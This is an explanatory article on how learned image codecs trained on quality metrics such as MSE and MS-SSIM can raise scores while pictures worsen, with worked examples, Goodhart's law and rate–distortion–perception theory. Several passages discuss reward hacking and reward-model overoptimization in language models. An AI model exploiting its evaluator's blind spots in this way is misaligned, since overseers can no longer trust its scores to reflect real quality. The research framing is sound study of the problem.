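# Image quality metrics as training targets: how optimising the score can make pictures worse

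## How a quality metric is tested, and what changes when it becomes a training target

An image quality metric is a formula or computer model that gives a picture a score meant to predict how people would rate it. Asking people directly requires recruiting viewers, controlling their screens and collecting thousands of answers, so people who design picture formats or tune encoders rely on metrics for nearly all day-to-day decisions.

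Researchers built most of these metrics to judge existing pictures, but developers now also use them as training targets. A training target, or objective, is the quantity that training adjusts a system's parameters to improve. Training on a metric nearly always raises its score. True quality, meaning what human viewers judge in controlled tests, may rise, stay the same or fall. Image compression is convenient for studying the gap between score and quality because the metric is explicit and anyone can show the resulting pictures to viewers.

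### Lossy compression and the rate–distortion loss

A codec is a pair of programs, an encoder that turns a picture into a file and a decoder that turns the file back into a picture. An uncompressed colour photograph usually takes 24 bits per pixel, eight each for red, green and blue. A lossy codec reduces this to a bit or two per pixel, often much less, by giving up exact recovery. *End-to-end Optimized Image Compression* (2016) points out that some error is unavoidable when a codec works with continuous numbers, because a finite code can hold only finitely many values and the encoder has to round. Coarser rounding makes the file smaller but increases the error.

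Engineers write this trade as

L = R + λD.

R is the rate, or file size, usually in bits per pixel (bpp). D is the distortion, the error between the original and decoded pictures as measured by a quality metric. The weight λ sets how much distortion counts relative to rate, so a large λ produces larger files and more faithful pictures. Some authors multiply R by λ instead, which reverses its effect. *Learning End-to-End Lossy Image Compression* (2020) calls minimising R + λD the core problem of the field.

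In a learned codec, the encoder and decoder are neural networks trained to minimise the rate–distortion loss L. *Enhanced Residual SwinV2 Transformer for Learned Image Compression* (2023) describes a typical one. The encoder turns the picture x into numbers y, the codec rounds these to ŷ, and the decoder rebuilds a picture x̂ from ŷ. Another model estimates the probability of each rounded value, and the rate is the expected value of −log₂ p(ŷ), so a value with probability 1/8 takes three bits. For the distortion D, the paper uses either the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values, or 1 − MS-SSIM. MS-SSIM is a hand-designed metric that compares local brightness, contrast and structure at several scales and equals 1 for a perfect match.

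Both are full-reference metrics, which compare the processed picture with the original. The textbook chapter *Image metrics* explains that a no-reference metric has to score a picture without comparing it to another. Papers usually report MSE as PSNR, which is 10·log₁₀(MAX²/MSE) decibels, where MAX is the largest possible pixel value. PSNR falls whenever MSE rises, so the two rank any set of pictures in the same order.

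Nothing in L refers to a viewer. Whatever people care about in the picture has to enter through D.

### Validation by correlation

Researchers test a metric by distorting original pictures in known ways, asking people to rate the results, and comparing those ratings with the metric's scores. Much of this work has used two datasets. LIVE, from 2006, contains 29 originals and 779 distorted versions. TID2013 contains 25 originals and 3,000 distorted versions, made with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths each. In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2021) classify the distortions in both datasets as traditional ones, such as artificial noise, blur and JPEG compression.

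The usual test of a quality metric is Spearman's rank correlation between its scores and human ratings. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which replaces each rating and each score with its rank, then correlates the two lists of ranks. The result runs from −1 to 1. If the metric ranks five pictures in the same order as viewers do, except that it swaps two neighbours, the coefficient is 0.9. Only the order counts, so a metric can badly misjudge the size of the differences between pictures and still score 1.

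Good metrics do very well on LIVE. In the published coefficients that Ding and colleagues collected, MS-SSIM reaches 0.951, FSIM (which compares edges and other low-level features) 0.963 and VIF (which estimates how much of the original's information survives) 0.964. On TID2013 the same three reach 0.786, 0.802 and 0.677, so VIF drops from first to last. The two datasets also use different originals and viewers, but TID2013's longer list of distortions is a likely reason for the difference. Ding and colleagues also warn that heavy reuse of these test sets invites overfitting, where designers keep adjusting a metric until it suits the distortions in the set, and it then does poorly on others.

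A coefficient can also be high because the test pictures differ widely in quality. *JPEG AIC2026* (Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues, 2026) estimates the spacing of TID2013's five distortion levels in just-noticeable differences (JND). A viewer has an even chance of noticing a difference of one JND. Neighbouring levels are about 2 JND apart, and only the two mildest fall in the range of high-quality compression. A metric can rank such pictures correctly and still fail to measure the much smaller differences between two good encoders.

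Mohammadi and colleagues' own dataset has 70 originals and 9,618 compressed versions, in steps of about 0.2 JND (just-noticeable differences). When they ran 36 metrics on it, the metrics disagreed more as the steps shrank, and disagreed particularly about the artefacts (visible flaws) of learned codecs. The dataset has no human ratings yet, and its spacing comes from a metric, so the disagreement shows that some of the 36 are wrong, but not which ones. However, they cite an earlier evaluation against human ratings, in which metrics that matched viewers' judgements well on conventional codecs often failed on learned ones.

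### Judging, choosing and training

The value of a correlation depends on how the metric is used. Someone who only wants to judge finished pictures needs it to rank pictures like those in the test set, which were made without the metric. For this use, a coefficient of 0.95 can be taken roughly at face value.

An encoder can also use a metric to choose among settings. Conventional encoders try several ways of coding a picture and keep the one with the lowest combination of distortion and rate. *Feature-Preserving Rate-Distortion Optimization in Image Coding for Machines* (2024) formulates this as a search over a set of possible operating points. With four quality settings, the most harm a bad metric can do is pick the worst one, and an engineer can inspect all four results. This protection is weaker when the encoder chooses settings block by block, which is easy to do if the metric's error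 is a sum over blocks, as squared error is. A picture with a thousand blocks and four options for each has 4^1000 possible outcomes, far too many to inspect.

Training a network goes further by computing a gradient at every step. It calculates how much a small change to each pixel value in the decoded picture would lower D, then works back through the network to find how each parameter should change. Ding and colleagues trained for up to 500,000 steps in each of two stages. The method requires only that the metric be differentiable, meaning that small changes in the pixels must produce small, calculable changes in the score. Nobody specifies in advance which pictures the network may produce. If the metric does not respond to some change in the picture, its gradient in that direction is zero, and training does not discourage the change.

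### Two bits for brightness and colour

The danger can be calculated exactly for a small invented codec that has two bits to divide between brightness and colour in part of a picture. It gives a bits to brightness and b bits to colour, with a + b = 2. With no bits, each squared error is 1. Each added bit halves the rounding step, which quarters the squared error, so brightness error is 4^(−a) and colour error is 4^(−b). Viewers mind both equally, so the true error is the sum, 4^(−a) + 4^(−b), but the metric measures only brightness error.

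Metrics that use only brightness are common. In the comparison by Mohammadi and colleagues, PSNR, SSIM, MS-SSIM, FSIM and VIF all took a single brightness channel as input, computed as Y = 0.2125R + 0.7154G + 0.0721B. Raising red by 10 and lowering green by 3 changes the colour but moves Y by only about 0.02. Ding and colleagues wanted to train networks on colour pictures, so they first had to modify their brightness-only metrics to score red, green and blue separately and average the results.

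Now validate the metric. An older encoder always sets a = b, and researchers collect its pictures at several file sizes.

| Total bits | a | b | Metric's error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

True error is exactly twice the metric's error in every row, so the rank correlation is 1, the highest possible. A metric that also measured colour would get the same coefficient, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

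Next, hold the budget at two bits and let an optimiser reduce the metric's error.

| a | b | Metric's error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.177 | 0.530 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.088 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0625 | 1.0625 |

The optimiser ends at a = 2, b = 0. The metric's error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.0625, but the true error has risen from 0.5 to 1.0625. If the old two-to-one relation still held, the true error would be 0.125, so the actual value is 8.5 times larger than expected.

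The older encoder already had the best possible split, because the product of the two errors is always 4^(−2), or 1/16, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have their smallest sum when they are equal. Every shift that improves the score therefore raises the true error, though the early shifts raise it only a little. Shifting the first quarter of a bit cuts the metric's error by 29 per cent and raises the true error by 6 per cent, while shifting the last quarter of a bit adds 0.27 to the true error, more than half its starting value. Someone who used this metric to choose among a few settings close to the old one might never notice a problem.

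The problem occurs even without a fixed budget. When training minimises L = R + λD, a bit spent on colour adds one to the rate R without reducing the distortion D, so training removes it whatever the value of λ.

The metric always had this fault, but it was hidden because the older encoder treated brightness and colour alike. Brightness was therefore enough to judge that encoder's pictures. A training target has to detect every distortion the optimiser can produce, including those that no existing encoder has produced and no dataset contains.

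Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. In their model, a system divides limited resources among several attributes that people value, but its objective includes only some of them. If the optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the system could still raise the objective by moving resources from an omitted attribute to an included one. They add that the end state need not be bad. If viewers hardly noticed colour, b = 0 would be a sensible choice.

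### Blind spots and misweighting

The metric in the example has a blind spot, which is a change to the picture that people see but that doesn't affect the score. With misweighting, the change does affect the score, but much more or much less than it affects people's judgement of the picture. A real example is SSIM, the single-scale forerunner of MS-SSIM. According to work that Mohammadi and colleagues review, it overstates differences in finely detailed regions, a fault that MS-SSIM largely avoids.

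The same codec shows how much the distinction matters. Suppose the metric's error is 4^(−a) + w·4^(−b), where w = 1 would match the viewers. As long as both kinds of information get some bits, the metric's error is lowest when the two terms are equal, at a − b = log₄(1/w). With w = 1/4, the optimiser sets a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, for a true error of 0.625, somewhat worse than the 0.5 reached with w = 1. With w = 1/16, it sets a = 2 and b = 0, the same as under the blind metric.

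The two metrics give different results when the budget is raised to six bits. The metric with w = 1/16 leads to a = 4, b = 2 and a true error of 0.066, about twice the best achievable value of 0.031. Under the blind metric, all six bits still go to brightness, and the true error stays just above 1. A bigger file therefore still looks better when the metric misweights colour, although some bits are wasted, but no file size repairs the colour when the metric ignores it.

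Wrong weights and blind spots also need different repairs. An engineer can correct a weight by fitting w to human ratings, provided that the rated pictures vary brightness and colour separately. The older encoder's pictures are useless for this because every w from zero upwards gives a perfect rank correlation on them. A blind spot requires a new term in the metric. An injective metric's internal representation keeps enough information that only the original gets the perfect score. Such a metric has no complete blind spots, but it can misweight as badly as any other.

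Researchers who train language models have found the same problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes optimisation as forcing a system's outputs into the null space of the evaluator, the set of differences between outputs that do not affect the evaluator's score.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data is apt to break down once somebody uses it to steer events. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Strathern in 1997. Either version covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four of them, and two, the regressional and the extremal, bear directly on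 quality metrics. (The other two involve interventions that change what causes what, and agents with goals of their own.)

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Write the metric as M = G + noise, where G is the true goal. Selecting pictures with a high M favours both high G and noise that happens to raise the score, so the selected pictures are on average worse than their scores. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the share of the apparent gain that is real equals Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(noise)). If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of G, a picture that scores ten points above average on the metric is on average eight points better in true quality, so a higher score still means a better picture on average.

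That reassurance depends on the noise rarely taking very large values. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on how often the discrepancy between the goal and the measure is very large. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. The strong form is more likely when the discrepancy has a long tail.

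In extremal Goodhart, selection for the metric pushes the system into a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds, either because the relation was a simplification that fitted only the observed cases or because the new region follows different rules. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between the two variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal one harder to anticipate. The two-bit codec is a pure case of extremal Goodhart. There was no noise, and the true error was exactly twice the metric's error wherever a = b, but the optimiser moved off that line.

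*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this into its definition of reward hacking. A proxy is a score that correlates with the true objective on the behaviour of some base system, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true objective lower than it was under the base system. In the codec example, the base system is the older encoder. The metric correlated perfectly with the true objective on that encoder's pictures, but the codec optimised for the metric still did worse. By this definition, then, a validation score depends on both the metric and the pictures used to test it.

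### The measured curve

Measuring how true quality changes during optimisation takes far more human judgments than most projects can collect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human judges. They studied language models, where the counterpart of a learned quality metric is a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. They treated the score from one large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true or "gold" score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and then optimised against the proxies. They did this in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

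They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised system's answers have moved from the original system's. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This comes to 0.64 for a choice among four answers and to about 10 for a choice among 60,000, which gives some feeling for how different a short list is from a wide search. The gold score followed

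gold score = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, with α and β fitted to the data. In the best-of-n formula the true score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β, is back where it started at α/β and goes on down from there. Gao and colleagues settled on that formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so held up for longer. Simple regressional noise cannot produce a decline, and they attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant.

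In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a follow-up study, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how much extra preference data helps. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The height of the peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, though log M alone fitted nearly as well in several settings. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent. Their theory also implies that the safe amount of optimisation, measured as divergence, grows with log M. Both studies used text, and a model in place of people, so they apply to pictures only by analogy. The analogy is closest for metrics that are themselves networks fitted to human choices.

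The true score does not always rise and then fall as the proxy is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest exception, a proxy that is wrong by a constant amount, which still ranks everything correctly, so optimising it never lowers the true score. The same paper cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true score may also improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

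The two-bit codec can produce two of these shapes with the same metric. If optimisation starts from a = b = 1, the true error rises immediately. If the older encoder had neglected brightness, with a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, the true error would start at 0.625, fall to 0.5 and then rise to 1.0625. Throughout, the metric's error halves with every half bit moved to brightness, so its value can't be used to tell when to stop.

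## Mean squared error: a target that registers every difference and still produces blur

Mean squared error is the oldest training target in image compression and still the most common. For an original x and a decoded picture y, each with N pixel values,

MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)².

In an ordinary eight-bit picture, the values run from 0 to 255. If every value is off by 10, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is 10·log₁₀(255²/100), or 28.1 dB. Doubling the MSE always lowers the PSNR by 10·log₁₀ 2, or about 3 dB.

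Only the original image gets a perfect mean squared error of zero, because squares are never negative and their sum is zero only if every term is zero. The gradient for a pixel is 2(yᵢ − xᵢ)/N, which is non-zero whenever the pixel is wrong. Squared error over red, green and blue also includes colour errors, which the faulty metric in the two-bit codec could ignore at any file size.

If a codec had enough bits for a perfect copy, every metric that registers all differences would have the same best picture, the original. With a lossy codec, some errors remain, and the training target determines which ones. It therefore matters how the target weights different errors, and squared error weights them badly.

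### Equal errors that look different

Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, altered a photograph of Einstein in six ways. One version is slightly brighter all over, another has stretched contrast, and the rest have noise, blur or heavy JPEG compression. The six differ obviously in quality, yet all have an MSE between 306 and 313. Moving the whole picture slightly to one side raises the MSE to about 870, with hardly any visible loss.

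They trace such failures to assumptions built into the formula. It takes no account of how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, how the error relates to the underlying picture, or whether each error is positive or negative. Adding 20 to every pixel gives an MSE of 400 and a somewhat brighter picture. Adding 20 to some pixels and subtracting it from others at random also gives an MSE of 400, but covers the picture in grain. The formula also weights all pixels equally, although noise that can't be seen in a patterned area is conspicuous on a face.

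### A pixel that is either black or white

Those pictures were made by hand. To see which errors training itself favours, suppose the file doesn't settle whether a certain pixel was 0 or 255, and the two are equally likely. If the decoder outputs g, the expected squared error is

½g² + ½(255 − g)² = 127.5² + (g − 127.5)².

The last term vanishes at g = 127.5, a mid-grey that the original never contains, and the expected error there is 16,256. Outputting either real value costs 32,512 on average, since the error is zero half the time and 65,025 the other half. Training on squared error therefore pushes the decoder towards grey. (Mean absolute error would charge 127.5 for every guess from 0 to 255, so it has no such preference in this case.)

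For any set of possible values, the expected squared error of a guess equals the variance of those values plus the squared distance between the guess and their average. The decoder that minimises this error therefore outputs the average of all the originals that could have produced the file, weighted by their probabilities.

An average of sharp pictures is usually blurred. Suppose a row of pixels is black (0) on the left and white (255) on the right, and the file narrows the position of the edge only to within four pixels, leaving five equally likely positions. Averaging the five possible rows gives those four pixels the values 51, 102, 153 and 204, which form a gradual ramp even though every possible original had a hard edge. Similarly, if the file doesn't record where each blade of grass lies, the average over all arrangements is a smooth green. *Image metrics* calls this the blurry-mean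 trap. It gets worse at low bitrates, because a smaller file is consistent with more possible originals.

Mean squared error registers the ramp as an error, but it penalises a sharp edge in the wrong place more than a soft one spread over all the possible places. Viewers would often prefer the sharp edge, so this is misweighting as defined in section 1.

### The perception–distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that part of the problem would remain even with a better metric. They studied image restoration, where an algorithm receives a damaged picture and estimates the original, but a decoder working from a lossy file is in much the same position.

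They separate distortion from perceptual quality. Distortion is the average error E[Δ(X, X̂)] between originals X and outputs X̂, where Δ can be any full-reference metric. Perceptual quality, as they use the term, is how well outputs pass for natural pictures, whether or not they resemble their originals. "Realism" is a safer word for it, because people who judge a codec usually care about resemblance too. They measure it by the distance d(p_X, p_X̂) between the probability distributions of natural pictures and outputs, where zero means perfect realism.

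The definition comes from a simple test, in which a viewer sees one picture and says whether it is natural or processed. The best possible judge is right with probability

½ + ½·d_TV(p_X, p_X̂).

Here d_TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For the two-value pixel, the judge always detects a decoder that outputs only 127.5. A decoder that outputs only 0 has an expected error of 32,512, and the judge is still right 75 per cent of the time because too many of the decoder's pixels are black. A decoder that picks 0 or 255 with equal probability has the same expected error, but the judge can only guess. Realism therefore requires plausible values that also vary as much as the originals do.

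The outputs with the lowest squared error can match the statistics of natural pictures only if that error is zero. The variance of the originals equals the variance of the averages that the best decoder produces plus the variance left over around those averages. The leftover variance is the smallest achievable squared error, so the lowest-error outputs vary less than natural pictures by exactly that amount.

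A more general argument covers other metrics. Let P(D) be the smallest distance from natural statistics that any algorithm can reach with distortion at most D. Lowering D can only rule algorithms out, so P(D) either stays the same or rises. Under a mild condition on the distance, P(D) is also convex, so realism suffers most from the last small reductions in error. Blau and Michaeli also proved that if a task loses information and a metric has a single best answer for it, some arbitrarily small change to the task will make the best answer depart from natural statistics, even if the original answer matched them. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) concludes that, for codecs, every distortion measure will produce artefacts on some data unless the file allows exact recovery.

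The argument so far doesn't establish how severe the conflict is for a particular metric, but Blau and Michaeli provide evidence from a comparison of 16 algorithms that enlarge pictures fourfold. They measured error with six full-reference metrics and realism with NIQE, a no-reference metric based on the statistics of natural pictures. For each of the six metrics, no algorithm had both the lowest error and the best realism, and among the leading algorithms, those with lower error had worse realism. However, NIQE only approximates viewers' judgments, and results from 16 algorithms can't show exactly which combinations of low error and high realism are unreachable.

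### Realism costs at most a doubling

Perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest achievable squared error, D*, a loss of about 3 dB of PSNR. A decoder can achieve this by picking at random from the originals consistent with the file, according to their probabilities. Its outputs then have exactly the statistics of natural pictures. Given the file, the true original and the output are independent draws from the same distribution, each with an average variance of D* around the mean, so their expected squared difference is 2D*.

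The coin-tossing decoder is this method applied to one pixel, and the bound is exact there, since 32,512 is twice 16,256. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021) showed in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* that, in general, the lowest error at perfect realism is D* + W². W is the Wasserstein-2 distance, the root-mean-square change needed to turn the collection of averaged pictures into the collection of natural ones under the best possible pairing. For the pixel, W is 127.5. They found that the full doubling is necessary when some components of the picture are perfectly recoverable and the rest not at all, which they think is unlikely in most practical restoration tasks.

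Restoring the right distribution can add much less error when partial information is available. Suppose a value is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and observed through noise of variance 1. The lowest-error guess is half the observation, with an error of 0.5. These guesses vary too little, with a variance of only 0.5. Multiplying them by √2 restores the right distribution without any random choice and raises the error to 0.586, an increase of 17 per cent, or 0.7 dB.

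Freirich and colleagues also proved that blending the averaged picture with the realistic one, pixel by pixel, gives the lowest error for every intermediate level of realism. For the two-value pixel, a half-and-half blend outputs 63.75 or 191.25 and has an expected error of 20,320, which adds only a quarter of the extra error that the realistic picture adds. But anyone who knows that the pixel must be black or white would reject both greys. The blend is optimal under Wasserstein distance, which shrinks as the output values get closer to the real ones, but the total variation distance is still 1, its maximum.

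### Adding file size to the trade-off

In restoration, somebody else has already damaged the picture. An encoder can choose what to keep. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, accordingly defined a rate–distortion–perception function,

R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P.

I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the output carries about the original, and its minimum is a lower bound on the file size. With no limit on P, this is Claude Shannon's classical rate–distortion function. Requiring perfect realism provably raises the curve for nearly any distortion measure, so at some levels of error a realistic codec needs more bits. For squared error, the earlier bound carries over as R(D, 0) ≤ R(D/2, ∞), which means that perfect realism at error D takes no more bits than ordinary coding at half that error.

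They illustrated this with 98 small codecs for handwritten digits, trained on squared error plus a realism term whose weight varied from codec to codec. The realism term came from a discriminator, a network trained alongside each codec to tell its output from real digits. The conflict was mild at high bit rates and severe at low ones. At two bits per digit, a file can take only four values, and the codecs trained on error alone produced four indistinct pictures. Those trained for realism produced clean and varied digits, but most were the wrong digit.

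Realism can't replace distortion as a target, because a decoder that ignored the file and output random natural photographs would achieve perfect realism but be useless as a codec.

### Whether the encoder has to change

One possible way to avoid the blur from squared error is to keep the encoder trained on it and replace only the decoder. Recent theory gives two answers about whether this works, depending on shared randomness, meaning random numbers that are available to both encoder and decoder and take up no space in the file.

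*Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory for the Quadratic Wasserstein Space* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) solves the squared-error case for any amount of shared randomness. Without shared randomness, the lowest error at perfect realism is exactly twice the ordinary minimum, and an encoder that minimises squared error is already optimal, so only the decoder needs to change. The doubling is exact because an optimal encoder's averaged outputs cannot lie any closer to natural pictures as a collection. If they did, pairing each natural picture with its nearest counterpart would define a codec with the same file size and an error below the minimum.

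Unlimited shared randomness lowers the mean squared error needed to achieve realism. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) gives the formula for a source of independent, normally distributed values. With perfect realism and a variance of 1, the minimum error is 2(1 − √(1 − 2^(−2R))), compared with 2^(−2R) when realism is not required.

| Bits per value | Lowest error | Realistic, unlimited shared randomness | Realistic, none |
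|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.871 | 1.280 | 1.741 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.586 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.268 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

At a tenth of a bit, realism adds 47 per cent to the error in the third column; at two bits, it adds less than 2 per cent. *A Self-Coupling Gaussian Extremal Inequality for Information-Constrained Optimal Transport* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the normal distribution is the worst case. Any other source with the same mean and variance can match or beat these errors at the same rate and level of realism. The result also holds when shared randomness is limited.

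In the regime with the smaller penalty, the encoder does have to change. An encoder that minimises squared error gives no bits to components whose variance is below a threshold. With two components of variance 100 and 1 and a threshold of 4, the first gets ½·log₂(100/4), or 2.3 bits, and the second gets nothing. In photographs, the low-variance components are often fine detail. Chen and Khisti report that with a realism constraint, every component receives some bits.

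Real codecs don't use large amounts of shared randomness, which seems to favour the first answer. In *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025) argue that the usual definition of realism is at fault because it concerns the statistics of everything a codec could output, which no viewer ever inspects. They replace it with a critic, a function that scores how untypical a single picture or a batch of pictures is. A codec can then reach the lower penalty without shared randomness, unless the batches are impractically large. If this result for long sequences of independent symbols also holds for photographs, an encoder trained only on squared error is discarding detail that viewers would have wanted it to keep.

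### Why codecs still train on squared error

Wang and Bovik list several advantages of squared error that few perceptual metrics share. It has no parameters to set, needs one multiplication and two additions per value, and is convex and differentiable. Convexity here means that the error, as a function of the decoded picture, has a single lowest point, and following the gradient from any picture leads straight to the original. Training a network is still a non-convex problem, but the metric adds no false minima. Orthogonal transforms, such as the frequency transforms in many conventional codecs, also preserve squared error, so an encoder can compute the pixel error without rebuilding the picture.

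Mean squared error is also hard to exploit. Sharpening the picture or raising its contrast improves the score only if the pixel values move closer to the original. Blur is the correct solution to the training problem rather than an exploit, and engineers can predict where it will appear. Being hard to exploit is important if a discriminator is later added to a codec's training, because the discriminator rewards anything that looks real and squared error keeps the output close to the original.

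In *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression*, Tatwawadi, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2026) write that PSNR poorly reflects perceptual quality. In their viewer study, conventional codecs needed more than twice as many bits as their codec to get the same rating. They still train that codec on squared error alone at first, then add the other losses and keep squared error to the end. Introducing the discriminator once the codec already produces reasonable pictures makes training more stable.

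The practice is common but not universal. The first stage of *CADC* (2026) already combines squared error with two losses that compare neural-network features of the pictures. *PerQ* (2026) describes plain rate–distortion training as the typical pipeline and begins with it. It then freezes the encoder and decoder and trains an additional network to compensate for the rounding error, with squared error as one of several losses. Qu and colleagues proved that a similar arrangement, in which only the receiving end restores realism, is optimal when encoder and decoder share no randomness.

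## Codecs trained for MS-SSIM and judged by people

Wang, Bovik and colleagues proposed the structural similarity index (SSIM) in *Image Quality Assessment* (2004) to take account of an error's surroundings, which squared error ignores. They reasoned that the light from a scene is the product of illumination and surface reflectance, and that objects keep their structure when the illumination changes. They therefore measured brightness and contrast separately from the remaining pattern, which they called structure. The multi-scale version, MS-SSIM, later became a common training target for learned codecs, and also the score researchers used to rank them.

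### Brightness, contrast and structure

SSIM compares windows of 11 × 11 pixels at the same place in the original x and the decoded picture y, with most weight on the central pixels. In each window, μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and σ_xy is the covariance, which measures how far the two patterns vary together. Brightness, contrast and structure each have a term:

l = (2μ_xμ_y + C₁) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)

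c = (2σ_xσ_y + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)

s = (σ_xy + C₃) / (σ_xσ_y + C₃)

A term equals 1 when the windows match in that respect. For eight-bit pictures, C₁ is 6.5, C₂ is 58.5 and C₃ is half of C₂. These constants keep the fractions stable when the denominators would otherwise be close to zero. SSIM for a window is the product l·c·s. The score for the picture is the average over all windows, and it equals 1 only for an exact copy.

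The terms are easier to interpret as losses. Subtracting the brightness term from 1 gives

1 − l = (μ_x − μ_y)² / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁),

which is the squared error in average brightness divided by roughly twice the squared brightness itself. What counts is the relative change. Wang and Bovik's group chose this form to agree with Weber's law, according to which the smallest brightness change that people notice is roughly proportional to the background brightness. The other two terms combine into

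1 − c·s = Var(x − y) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂).

The numerator is again a squared error, but with the average difference removed, and the denominator is the local contrast. The metric therefore penalises an error of the same size less in a textured window than in a smooth one. This matches contrast masking, the finding that noise is harder to see against a strong pattern.

Wang and colleagues tested SSIM on five altered versions of a photograph of boats, all with equal squared error, like the Einstein pictures in section 2. The version with a uniform brightness shift scored 0.99 and the one with a contrast stretch scored 0.92. The versions with speckled noise, blur and JPEG compression, which look much worse, scored 0.77, 0.71 and 0.69.

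How much detail a viewer can see depends on the screen and the viewing distance, so a single window size suits only some conditions. Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik addressed this in *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* by using five scales. Four times in a row, they blurred the picture slightly and halved its width and height. MS-SSIM compares contrast and structure at all five scales but brightness only at the coarsest, where one pixel stands for a block of about 16 × 16 original pixels. It raises each result to a power that sets its importance, then multiplies them together. From finest to coarsest, the powers are 0.0448, 0.2856, 0.3001, 0.2363 and 0.1333, and the brightness term shares the last one.

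The powers that weight each scale in MS-SSIM came from the judgments of eight people. For each of ten small pictures, they viewed versions that were each distorted at only one scale and picked a set that looked equally bad. On 344 JPEG and JPEG 2000 pictures, MS-SSIM then had a rank correlation of 0.966 with human ratings, compared with 0.901 for PSNR.

### Errors that cost almost nothing

If a codec's only error is to add 10 to every pixel, the PSNR is a poor 28.1 dB, but MS-SSIM barely drops. Contrast and structure do not change, so only the brightness term falls. Where the average pixel value is 180, that term is 0.9985, and raising it to the power of 0.1333 gives a score of 0.9998. A learned codec at about 0.2 bpp scores around 0.98 on some pictures, so the shift would increase its loss of 0.02 by only about 1 per cent.

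Contrast is less extreme. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) shows that the contrast term depends mainly on the proportion by which contrast changes. The penalty grows with the square of the change, so reducing a picture's contrast by 5 per cent lowers the term by about 0.0013, and reducing it by 10 per cent lowers it by about 0.0055. A network can therefore reduce contrast slightly with little effect on its score, but larger reductions are penalised much more.

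In very dark areas, by contrast, the metric exaggerates small differences. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) compares a black picture with one whose pixels all have the value 2. The two are hard to tell apart, but the formula gives an SSIM of 0.62 and an MS-SSIM of 0.94. Changing white from 255 to 253 barely lowers the score.

The effect on colour depends on how the metric handles the three channels. SSIM's designers tested it on brightness alone. Adding the colour channels made little difference on their JPEG and JPEG 2000 pictures, but they warned against assuming the same in general. If pictures are converted to grey before scoring, the metric misses colour differences, as section 1 describes, and *Understanding SSIM* gives examples of visibly different colours that score about 0.99. Scoring red, green and blue separately detects these differences but still gives them too little weight. In a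 bright, flat area, adding 10 to all three channels barely lowers the score, and adding 10 to red alone, which tints the picture, lowers it only a third as much.

MS-SSIM's tolerance of brightness and colour shifts across large areas is mostly harmless when judging JPEG pictures, because JPEG rarely causes such shifts. It matters more when training a codec, because bits used to encode the exact brightness of a sky hardly reduce the distortion D. Even without a rate term, the gradient that would correct the sky is very weak.

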